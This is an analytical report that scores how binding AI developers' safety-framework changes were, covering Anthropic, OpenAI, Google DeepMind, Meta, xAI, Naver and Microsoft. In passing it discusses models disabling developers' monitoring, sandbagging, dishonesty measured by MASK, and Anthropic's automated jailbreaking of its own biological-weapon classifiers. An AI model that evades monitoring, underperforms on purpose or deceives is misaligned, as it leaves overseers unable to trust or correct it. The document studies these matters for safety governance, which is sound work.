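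Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the test of whether two years' progress had been compressed into one with two alternatives. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The change is partly a tightening, since the first alternative could cover a model that the old test missed. It is also partly a loosening, since the second is harder to meet now that the acceleration must be attributed to automation.

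Version 3.4 clearly made the threshold harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, measured over at least three generations of models. And the trend must be "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power would together improve training threefold in a year without AI help, and ninefold with it. Two years at the slower rate also give a ninefold improvement (3 × 3), so progress has doubled and the model meets version 3.1's speed test. Now suppose that the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was also ninefold a year. Under version 3.4, the improvement would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9), and the model would fall far short.

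Anthropic intended this result. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and it argued that there is less reason to expect progress to accelerate if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That definition is coherent, but the change is still a loosening, because a company whose research depends heavily on AI could now stay below the threshold for longer.

Version 3.3 loosened the novel-weapons threshold in one respect and tightened it in another. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need, from design through deployment. This requires greater ability, but the harm now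 need only be comparable to COVID-19, which brings more weapons within scope.

Anthropic reworded the threshold only weeks before the general release of its Mythos-class models in June, which supports a score of 1. To justify going beyond 1, a coder would have to apply the February wording to those models' test results. Even if the models had crossed the threshold under that wording, the consequences for Anthropic would have been limited. Its plan at this threshold is to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers, while the stronger security remains a recommendation.

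Version 3.4 also loosened two rules on Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Each report had to cover every model publicly deployed at the time of publication, but now has to cover only those deployed as of a date up to 30 days earlier. The company cited secrecy and growth for the first change, and said the second would make it easier to produce a thorough report without last-minute additions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first under the new rules. The old rules score 2 because they would probably have imposed a small burden within weeks.

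The score for the automated-research threshold may still rise. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If that part depends on this threshold, the company raised the threshold only four months before its models reached it.

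## Loosenings at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic explained its largest loosening at length. Other developers have published shorter accounts or none, so a coder must rely more on the old and new wording and on what each company released around the same time. These five developers made 116 of the corpus's 230 loosenings, by Zhu's count. The table below lists scores for the main ones, and for one from Naver, on the same 0-to-3 scale. These scores are also a first attempt.

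| Developer and date | What it loosened | Evidence from around that time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 Apr 2025 | Limits on highly persuasive models | Recent models at "medium", which permitted release | 0 |
| OpenAI | A fixed risk ceiling for models with safeguards | First High designation three months later | 1 |
| OpenAI | Full safeguards regardless of what rivals do | Same | 1 |
| OpenAI | Testing of models derived from older ones | Increasingly frequent releases | 1 |
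| OpenAI | Outside access and independent audits | o3, the next day | 1 |
| OpenAI | Two triggers for biological weapons | None on how close models were | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind, 22 Sep 2025 | The automated-research threshold | No declaration that it was near | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Deployment rules for models at a critical level | Chemical and biological alert the month before | 2 |
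| Meta, 7 Apr 2026 | "Do not release" at the High level | Muse Spark, the next day, High before mitigation | 0 or 2 |
| Meta | "Stop" at the Critical level | Muse Spark below Critical | 0 |
| xAI, 20 Aug 2025 | Outside testing of safeguards | No published account | Unknown |
| xAI, 30 Jun 2026 | A numerical limit on dishonesty | No published account | Unknown |
| Naver, 7 Jul 2026 | Quarterly evaluations | Only ever a "goal" | Unknown |
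| Microsoft, Feb 2026 | Framework review every six months | At most one discussion a year at stake | Unknown |

### OpenAI's revision on the eve of o3

OpenAI replaced its first framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its reasoning model o3. The original, OpenAI (2023), graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. The new version dropped persuasion, which looked convenient because recent OpenAI models had reached medium risk in that area.

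But a medium rating for persuasion meant only that a model could write about as persuasively as a typical human, for example in an op-ed for a reputable newspaper. Under the old text, OpenAI could deploy any model rated medium or lower once its safeguards were in place, and only a high rating triggered tighter security. To be rated high, a model had to be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI's models were well short of that, so the limit scores 0. The change did free OpenAI from a duty to keep testing for persuasion, but it was already running those tests.

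OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the exclusion follows largely from how OpenAI defined severe harm. In its old framework, OpenAI had warned that a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. The new definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election might not qualify. The old persuasion category also included tests for deception and social engineering. OpenAI now lists related abilities among its Research Categories, which it studies but sets few firm release limits for.

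OpenAI also abolished the "low" and "medium" grades, saying that they had played no operational part in its work. But under the old rules, OpenAI could deploy a model that scored high without safeguards only if safeguards brought its score down to medium. OpenAI now requires safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group and leadership judge to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI reasonably called the old method of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed. A model can pass such a test by refusing the questions, even if a determined attacker could easily get around the refusals. Examining each safeguard separately should reveal more. But replacing the old ceiling with a judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient removed a fixed standard that outsiders could hold the company to. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create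 a meaningful risk of severe harm, so the ceiling scores 1.

### Triggers, variants and outside testers

OpenAI dropped two of its old thresholds for biological weapons in the same revision. Under the 2023 text, a model that let an expert develop any novel threat was high risk, and one that let anyone create a known threat was critical. Under the 2025 text, help for experts counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous, and a model that helps novices make known weapons is rated High, no matter how complete the help is. The second change affects what OpenAI must do, because the old framework barred it from developing a critical model further until safeguards had reduced the risk, while the High level mainly restricts deployment and requires better security.

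OpenAI's changelog explains the two remaining levels in general terms but does not list these changes. The score is unknown without evidence of how close OpenAI's models were to either trigger. OpenAI also tightened some thresholds. For example, the Critical level for cyberattacks used to require working exploits across all software projects, and now requires them in "many" hardened critical systems.

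OpenAI loosened its testing of derived models in a footnote. It had promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under the footnote, models that OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned (trained further) or quantised (compressed by storing their weights less precisely) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the model they came from was below High, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. According to Zhu, the changelog does not mention this exemption.

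Testing every compressed copy of a weak model would probably be a waste of time. Fine-tuning is a harder case, because one reason OpenAI gave for the revision was that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A variant could therefore become more capable than the model it came from, and it would lose its exemption only if someone at OpenAI suspected this. OpenAI was releasing models more often than ever, so the old testing duty was becoming more of a burden. No known release of a variant would have breached that duty, and the change scores 1.

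The old framework also promised that independent third parties would audit OpenAI's risk evaluations and that the company would continue to give external researchers and governments access to its models. Under the new text, OpenAI will work with outside testers if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". Zhu points out that none of the changelog's twelve items mentions the weakening of the access promise. OpenAI therefore gave no specific reason for the change. It did say that frequent releases require automated tests that scale. Slow outside evaluations are hard to combine with frequent releases.

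The promise of access applied to every release, including o3, which came out the next day. That supports a score of 1, but a coder who found that outsiders had tested o3 under the old terms would lower the score to 0. The audit promise was always weaker than it sounded, because the Safety Advisory Group could decide how often audits took place.

### What rivals do

The April 2025 revision also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among frontier developers. The reasoning is that safeguards on one company's model do less good when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The clause's conditions are meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and OpenAI must share information to show that it remains more protective than the rival.

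OpenAI could also accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without formally invoking the clause. Its framework lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the things the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and that part of the framework does not require a public announcement.

These changes did not free OpenAI from any obligation on the day of the revision, because it had not yet treated a model as High. But the company expected such models soon and first designated one as High in July, so the old, unconditional requirement scores 1. A higher score would need evidence that OpenAI could not have met that requirement in July, or that a rival's conduct had influenced what OpenAI accepted.

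Google DeepMind followed in September with version 3.0 of its framework. Zhu found that this version allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds, compared with competitors' models, when it decides on deployment. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Anthropic's exception dated from October 2024, so all three companies now had some way to take rivals' conduct into account.

The argument for these provisions is strongest when a dangerous capability is already freely available, since withholding one more model then deprives legitimate users of a lot and hinders attackers little. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If company A relaxes a safeguard because company B has released a similar model without it, company C can cite both, and B has less reason to restore the safeguard. Each step adds little risk, but the total could be large. OpenAI's rule that it must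 remain more protective than its rival limits this, although "more protective" could mean only slightly more.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over interpretation

OpenAI can also loosen a commitment in practice by reading it narrowly. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The release led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had met its framework's requirements. The framework's wording had not changed since April 2025, so there is no revision to classify.

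At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires strong security controls and safeguards against misuse. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can hack might disable the systems its developer uses to monitor it. This last requirement is ambiguous because the framework says such a model could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

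On a narrow reading, OpenAI needs the misalignment safeguards only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. On a broad reading, it needs them for every model with High cyber capability, because the autonomy condition appears in the description of the risk, not in the list of requirements.

The broad reading fits the rest of the document better. In its entry on long-range autonomy, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any tracked area. Such a report may argue that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report rather than treat it as a reason not to write one. The narrow reading has some support, though, because the entry is in a column headed "Potential response" and because safeguards against a model acting on its own would be less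 urgent if it could not do so for long.

The precautionary label complicates matters further, because the framework's requirements apply to models that reach High, and OpenAI had not firmly concluded that this one did. But treating a model as High is not much of a precaution if the company skips some of the safeguards for High models.

The ambiguity may have had legal consequences, because the document that OpenAI later designated as its framework under California's SB 53 dates only from 28 May. OpenAI had a chance to settle the wording when it rewrote the Preparedness Framework later in 2026. If a later version limits the safeguards to autonomous models, a coder should record a loosening under the broad reading and a clarification under the narrow one. The bindingness score would then depend on whether OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex widely in-house without those safeguards.

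### Google DeepMind: a threshold reached only in hindsight

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 22 September 2025, changed the threshold for models that accelerate AI research. The old wording, as Zhu reproduces it, covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new wording covers a model that "has been used" to do so, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

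Zhu codes this as a loosening because the threshold lost its only number. That is debatable, since "2x" was just an example, and Zhu's rules generally treat a changed example as immaterial if the rule behind it remains. But outsiders could at least use the number to get an idea of what Google meant by "substantially".

The loss of "can" is a better reason to code the change as a loosening. Suppose tests in March suggest that a new model could double the pace of research, staff start using it in April, and the acceleration becomes measurable in October. Google would have reached the old threshold in March but would reach the new one in October, so the protections that depend on the threshold could come seven months later.

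The new baseline is also vaguer. "Historical rates" could include recent years in which AI was already speeding up research, which would make the baseline faster and harder to exceed substantially. Google had not declared any model near this threshold, and without evidence either way the score is unknown.

The deployment rules that Google changed were closer to binding. Version 3.0 let Google consider rivals' risk levels and made it optional to update safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. Google had said that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Under version 3.0, it "may be updated if deemed necessary". These rules matter only for models near a critical level, but Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off Google's alert for chemical and biological weapons the month before. That supports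 a score of 2 for those weapons, but not for other risks. If Google had already planned to keep the safety case up to date and ignore its rivals, the score should fall to 0.

Google said the revision strengthened the framework, and in some ways it did, such as by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. But by Zhu's strict standard, Google's announcement did not fully disclose any of the revision's 17 loosenings, and its changelog for the next revision did not fully disclose any of the six in that one. Google has therefore given no specific reason for making safety-case updates optional or for dropping "can". Both edits might have good explanations. For instance, a team that keeps a safety case current through other monitoring may not want to promise a new round of attacks every time.

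### Meta: from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta looks like the clearest example of a developer loosening a commitment just before it would have stopped a release. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and changed its instruction for models at the High level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It released Muse Spark the next day.

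Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, assessed the model as meeting the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards. Meta could not rule out that a public release without safeguards would materially contribute to the scenarios it was worried about. It rated the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower. After adding refusals, detection of persistent misuse and longer-term monitoring of suspicious users, Meta also rated the remaining chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

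The old text can be read as blocking the release or as allowing it after mitigation. In the passage that Zhu quotes, Meta promised that if its evaluations put a model at High, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Taken literally, this rules out releasing Muse Spark. But in the same passage Meta also said it would "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", which would make little sense if a mitigated model could never be released. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary on the original version, gives the second reading, that a model providing significant uplift must be mitigated before external release.

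The commitment scores 0 on the second reading, because the old framework already allowed what Meta did in April 2026, and at least 2 on the literal reading. A score of 3 would require showing that Muse Spark was also High under the old definition, because Meta changed the definition in the same revision. The old High level required "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic outcome, and the new one requires that the model "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The two definitions are similar enough that Muse Spark may well have met both.

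The reading that allows mitigation seems more plausible, so this change is weaker evidence for the claim than its timing suggests. The headline instruction, "Do not release", still mattered because an employee who wanted to delay Muse Spark in March could have cited it, and Meta's leaders would have had to explain why it did not apply.

The revision also tightened this commitment in some respects, and Zhu codes it as mixed. Meta will now deploy a High model only with strong additional evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack. The main standard for both upper levels used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that it was an essential factor. Now the model need only be a material factor. More models may therefore reach the upper levels, but fewer of them will stay unreleased.

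Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous". In the framework, Meta argues that it should control significant risks without eliminating the benefits of its models. The changelog shows this change clearly by giving the old and new instructions for every level, which is much better disclosure than Google's.

Meta's new approach relies heavily on safeguards, and the evidence on how well Muse Spark's work is mixed. In Meta's tests, the deployed system refused 98.0% of hazardous biology requests in one set and 99.4% of chemical agent requests in another. But simulated attackers who adapted over several turns got the underlying model to violate content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered disallowed content in general and left out the extra protections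 in Meta's product, so it does not show that the biological safeguards would fail, but it illustrates why "sufficient mitigations" is a harder standard to check than a ban.

According to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that its next model reached High, this time in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. It added safeguards and released the model on 9 July, 93 days after the revision, so a coder using a strict 90-day window would have missed the release.

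Meta changed its instruction at the Critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", but the change was smaller than it sounds. The old framework required Meta to stop only if it could not mitigate the risk, and the new one allows it to continue only if it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The practical difference is that Meta no longer explicitly promises to stop. Meta rated Muse Spark below Critical in every area, and in cybersecurity it found a substantial gap between the model and even the scenarios that define High. The old instruction therefore scores 0, and loosening it counts modestly against the claim.

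### xAI, Naver and Microsoft

There is no account from xAI of its revisions, so there are no stated reasons to weigh against the criticism. In its draft framework of February 2025, the company promised that outsiders would test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. Zhu notes that the first full version, of 20 August, dropped this promise. A company learns less from testing its own safeguards than from having outsiders test them, because its staff may share the blind spots of the people who built them.

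xAI could fairly reply that the earlier text was a draft, and people expect drafts to change. To score the promise, a coder would need to know whether outsiders had tested the safeguards on xAI's models that summer. If they had, the commitment had slack. If xAI had released a model without such tests, it would score 3.

In its June 2026 revision, xAI dropped its commitment to deploy only systems with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it appears to believe. xAI had also planned to add limits based on other benchmarks. The new version instead applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, and gives no replacement figure.

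The old limit was lenient, since a model could lie in almost half the test cases and still pass, but it was one of the few commitments in any framework that an outsider could check by running a public test. Meta reported MASK scores of 90.3% for GPT-5.4, 89.1% for Muse Spark, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those are rates of honesty, the first three models would have met xAI's limit easily and Gemini might have missed it. The score for this change depends on the dishonesty rate of xAI's own models in June. A rate of 20% would mean the limit was far from binding, while 48% would suggest that xAI removed it just as it was about to bind.

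"Systemic risk" is a term from the EU's AI Act, so xAI may have been aligning its text with European rules. That would explain the new wording but not why xAI removed the number, since the text could have included both. Zhu also found no published justification for this revision, though SB 53 may have required one. Whether xAI broke that rule depends on its revenue and on what counts as a material modification, which the law does not define.

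Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this schedule with an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver said in its press release that separate criteria for context, use and impact would replace a single criterion based on performance. Zhu codes the change as a loosening because the fixed schedule is gone, but testing before launch may catch more problems than testing on a fixed schedule. The old schedule was also only a goal, and there is no public evidence of how closely Naver followed it.

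In February 2026, Microsoft switched from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it yearly. The change is a useful contrast because little depended on it. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that the aim was "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice does require signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year, but Microsoft could have met that requirement while still reviewing its framework every six months.

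No public record shows whether Microsoft held its six-monthly discussions, so we don't know whether the commitment was binding. But even if Microsoft had been missing them, the change spared it at most one meeting a year, which could not have delayed a product. This loosening therefore belongs with the low-stakes changes in the comparison of high-stakes and low-stakes changes. It also shows how a legal minimum can weaken a voluntary commitment if a company treats the law as a reason to do no more than it requires.

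## Tightenings that cost little

The developers in Zhu's corpus loosened existing commitments three times as often as they strengthened them, but they also added 173 new ones. A tightening may add little cost because its threshold is far from being reached, because it has no consequences, or because the developer was already doing what it requires or was legally obliged to. The table below scores ten examples on the 0-to-3 scale of added cost, and these scores are again a first attempt. All ten seemed at first sight to add little cost, so they can't show how common such tightenings are.

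| Developer and date | What it added or strengthened | Why it may be cheap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 Mar 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Distant threshold | 1 |
| OpenAI, 15 Apr 2025 | Research Categories | No consequence attached | 1 |
| OpenAI | Publishing test findings with each frontier release | Existing practice | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, 22 Sep 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation | Distant threshold | Unknown |
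| Google DeepMind | Safety cases for large internal deployments | Distant threshold | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 24 Feb 2026 | Risk Reports | Existing practice and legal duty, in part | 1 |
| Anthropic | Outside review of some Risk Reports | Distant threshold | 0 |
| Anthropic | A Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals that Anthropic can change | 1 |
| Meta, 7 Apr 2026 | 57 new commitments | Legal duty, for some | Unknown |
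| Anthropic, 8 Jul 2026 | Disclosing redactions in Risk Reports | Existing practice | 0 |

### Distant thresholds

In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic added a threshold called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote at the time that all its models belonged under the ASL-2 standard. This meant it judged them to be well below CBRN-3, the existing threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training, and even further below CBRN-4. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards but had not yet worked out what those were.

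A score of 0 would still be too low because, although the safeguards were distant, Anthropic had to check Claude Opus 4 against the next safety level within weeks. But even a 1 may be too high, because the promise Anthropic dropped in the same revision would also have required it to prepare such tests.

Anthropic never had to build the ASL-4 safeguards. As Williams and Freund note, it never clearly defined them, and it abandoned them in version 3.0, eleven months later. By then Karnofsky thought keeping promises at this level could mean pausing for years. The promise can support both halves of the claim, because Anthropic made it when it required little and withdrew it when keeping it looked likely to be very burdensome.

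The burden of Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is harder to judge. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) applies the threshold to models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A model could be more persuasive than most people and still fall below that threshold. Google had also studied how generative AI manipulates people before adding it, so it probably already had some of the tests. Both points suggest that the threshold placed little burden on Google.

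However, Google has not published a finding that its models were far from the threshold in September 2025. It had not declared an alert for manipulation, but that is weak evidence because Google sets the alert level itself. Test results for that autumn's Gemini models would show how close they were to the threshold. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own framework five months earlier, so Google was not simply following its competitors.

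In the same revision, Google extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research. This could become burdensome, because a developer gains much of the benefit of such a model by using it in-house, and a review could delay that use. But Google also reworded a threshold for accelerating AI research in that revision, so that a model would reach it later. The new requirement may therefore take a long time to apply.

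Not every new threshold is distant enough to be an easy commitment. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner. Its models are likely to reach these levels before the critical ones, so how much the new levels constrain Google depends on what it has to do when a model reaches them.

### Research Categories and the missing consequence

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it introduced five Research Categories:

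- long-range autonomy;
- sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability;
- autonomous replication and adaptation;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI distinguishes its Research Categories from its three Tracked Categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a model that reaches the High or Critical level in a Tracked Category, but for Research Categories it promises only to work on threat models and better tests. It will track a capability once the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

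Research takes staff time, which supports a score of 1, or 0 if OpenAI's teams were already doing it. No test result in a Research Category, however alarming, triggers the safeguards that a Tracked Category requires. OpenAI must first decide to move the capability to the tracked list. There is a decent argument for this arrangement, since a company that can't yet measure sandbagging would struggle to set a sensible limit on it, and a bad limit could block harmless models or give false comfort.

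One of the five, nuclear and radiological threats, was already in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which graded them together with chemical and biological threats. Moving them to the new category was therefore a demotion, and a coder who looked only at the new list would mistake this loosening for an addition.

The Research Categories have had some influence on firmer duties. One of them, long-range autonomy, has no threshold of its own, but on the narrow reading of the framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, it helps decide whether OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment. On that reading, OpenAI would not have needed them for GPT-5.3-Codex.

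### Writing down what the company already does

OpenAI also said that it would "continue to publish" its safety findings with each frontier release, and named six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which it had already done so. The promise scores 0 because these dated releases show that the practice already existed. The new Safeguards Reports, which describe how OpenAI designs its protections and checks that they work, are a small but real addition. The "Capabilities Reports" in the same announcement are mostly the old Preparedness Scorecard under a new name.

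An even clearer example is in version 3.4, which requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. Anthropic noted in the changelog that its previous report already met this standard. In version 3.2, it "formalizes" a requirement to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors, which suggests that the briefings were already happening. But Anthropic also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. That change took some discretion away from the company's executives, so it scores at least 1.

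This kind of tightening is probably common in Zhu's data, because Zhu counts a present-tense description of a practice as a commitment of the strongest kind. If a developer has tested its safeguards monthly for years and then writes "we test our safeguards every month", the sentence counts as an added commitment even though it creates no new work for the staff.

Recording an existing practice as a commitment requires little of the company at first. But if testing later becomes slower or the findings more embarrassing, the company can no longer quietly stop testing.

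### Additions that follow the law

Meta's April 2026 revision, made three months after California's SB 53 took effect, contained 81 material changes, of which 57 were additions. Zhu does not sort the additions by whether the law required them. They make up almost a quarter of all the tightenings in the corpus, so sorting them would improve the test more than scoring any other revision.

A coder would compare each new sentence with the legal text and count only what goes beyond it. Some of the 57 could also describe what Meta was already doing, in which case they would have required little change.

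Zhu's counts are weak evidence that SB 53 encouraged additions. Additions were 26% of material changes (52 of 197) in the six revisions published before the law took effect, and 43% (121 of 283) in the six published afterwards. Leaving out Meta reduces the later figure to 32%, which is a small rise given how few revisions there were.

The EU Code, which Google signed in the summer of 2025, may have influenced the company's revision that September. According to Flynn and colleagues, the revision added detail on how Google identifies risks, analyses what its models can do, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code sets out the same steps in the same order. Google might have added this detail anyway, since it also cited lessons from using earlier versions of its framework. Either way, the additions required little extra work, because as a signatory Google had to follow those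 steps whether or not its own framework included them.

### Risk Reports: how much new work?

Anthropic added Risk Reports, outside review and the Frontier Safety Roadmap in the revision that dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund think the reports and the Roadmap help compensate for that loss. If they are right, the additions should require Anthropic to do something substantial.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations, whether it meets the matching standards, and why the benefits justify going ahead. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding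 that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

That is a lot of writing, but much of it was not new. Anthropic already published system cards (safety reports on particular models) with its releases, and it had promised sabotage reports on its most capable models before it wrote version 3.0. Williams and Freund say the contents also look broadly consistent with what developers must already report under SB 53 and the EU Code. The main additions are the overall judgement of risk and the public explanation for continuing, which Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer provides in a structured way.

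Public exposure may burden Anthropic more than the work does. The company has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Regulators, journalists or people suing the company could quote such an admission, and investors would read it. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals to justify a decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

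A finding of high risk in a Risk Report does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Risk Reports score 1 because they are new documents with no visible effect on products or release dates. A coder should raise the score if Anthropic ever delays a model because of what it found while writing a report.

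Outside review would burden Anthropic more if it happened, and would then score 2. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see everything except passages that it must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their criticism. However, Anthropic only has to commission a review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic had just concluded that its newest model had not reached even the lower of its two old research thresholds, so the promise scored 0.

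Later revisions both tightened and loosened the promise. The Trust's new power allows a review even when the threshold isn't met, but version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic can also avoid triggering an automatic review by redacting less, which would benefit readers.

Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard a competitor adopts, provided it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic need not delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome the promise as a way for developers to push each other to improve their safeguards. It could become expensive if a rival spent heavily on safety, but it can't force Anthropic to spend much more than the rival already has.

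### What happened to the Roadmap's goals

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic describes these in its framework as public goals and "not hard commitments". thezvi suspects Anthropic left them out of the policy itself because they change so often. Anthropic hopes they will still be a "forcing function" that pushes departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

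Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed, including these five from February 2026, so readers can check for changes.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 Apr 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; one later deadline moved by four and a half months |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 Apr 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
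| Publish policy proposals for managing industry-wide risk | 1 Jul 2026 | Declared complete as of 8 July; replaced in October |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 Oct 2026 | Reworded in July; retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Outperform outside hackers at finding jailbreaks | 1 Jan 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal looks the most demanding, since Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it. Through a bug bounty, the company pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same and tested it on eight of the bounty's questions against three generations of classifiers. The system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and beat it in the other 23. It took one or two days, where the bounties had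 taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but meeting the goal still took substantial work, which the company finished almost three months early.

The first security deadline is better evidence of a commitment that constrained Anthropic. The company had planned to finish an inventory by 15 May of what it would need to work under extreme security, such as on isolated networks. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September and reassigned the staff to a broader programme of security improvements. If it had kept the original date, it would have had to keep people on the project or report that it had missed the deadline.

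Anthropic has said that it will try not to lower its goals simply because it can't achieve them. That doesn't cover delaying a goal to do something else first, which is a common reason for missing deadlines. Putting the broader programme first may well have been right, since that programme was also meant to protect the models. The delayed project still produced results. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It considered the goal broadly achieved, although it had put little effort into the physical security controls the goal mentioned.

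Claude's constitution is the public document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company originally aimed to update it within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July, Anthropic changed this so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, and described the change as a clarification. If staff adopted a new version in January and deployed the model in June, the deadline would move from April to September.

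Anthropic retired the goal altogether 18 days after the target date. By its own account, it had tested its arguments about alignment less than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing its other reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to end a check, though the goal was to make such oversight systematic. Anthropic kept the 90-day rule.

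The data retention goal was easy to meet because it only required an internal study and a decision about whether to set another goal. Anthropic decided against one, saying it was already improving retention for certain future models and did not need a public deadline. Retaining data then proved commercially difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model to detect misuse across time and accounts. Many business customers found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 after talking to more than 100 of them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

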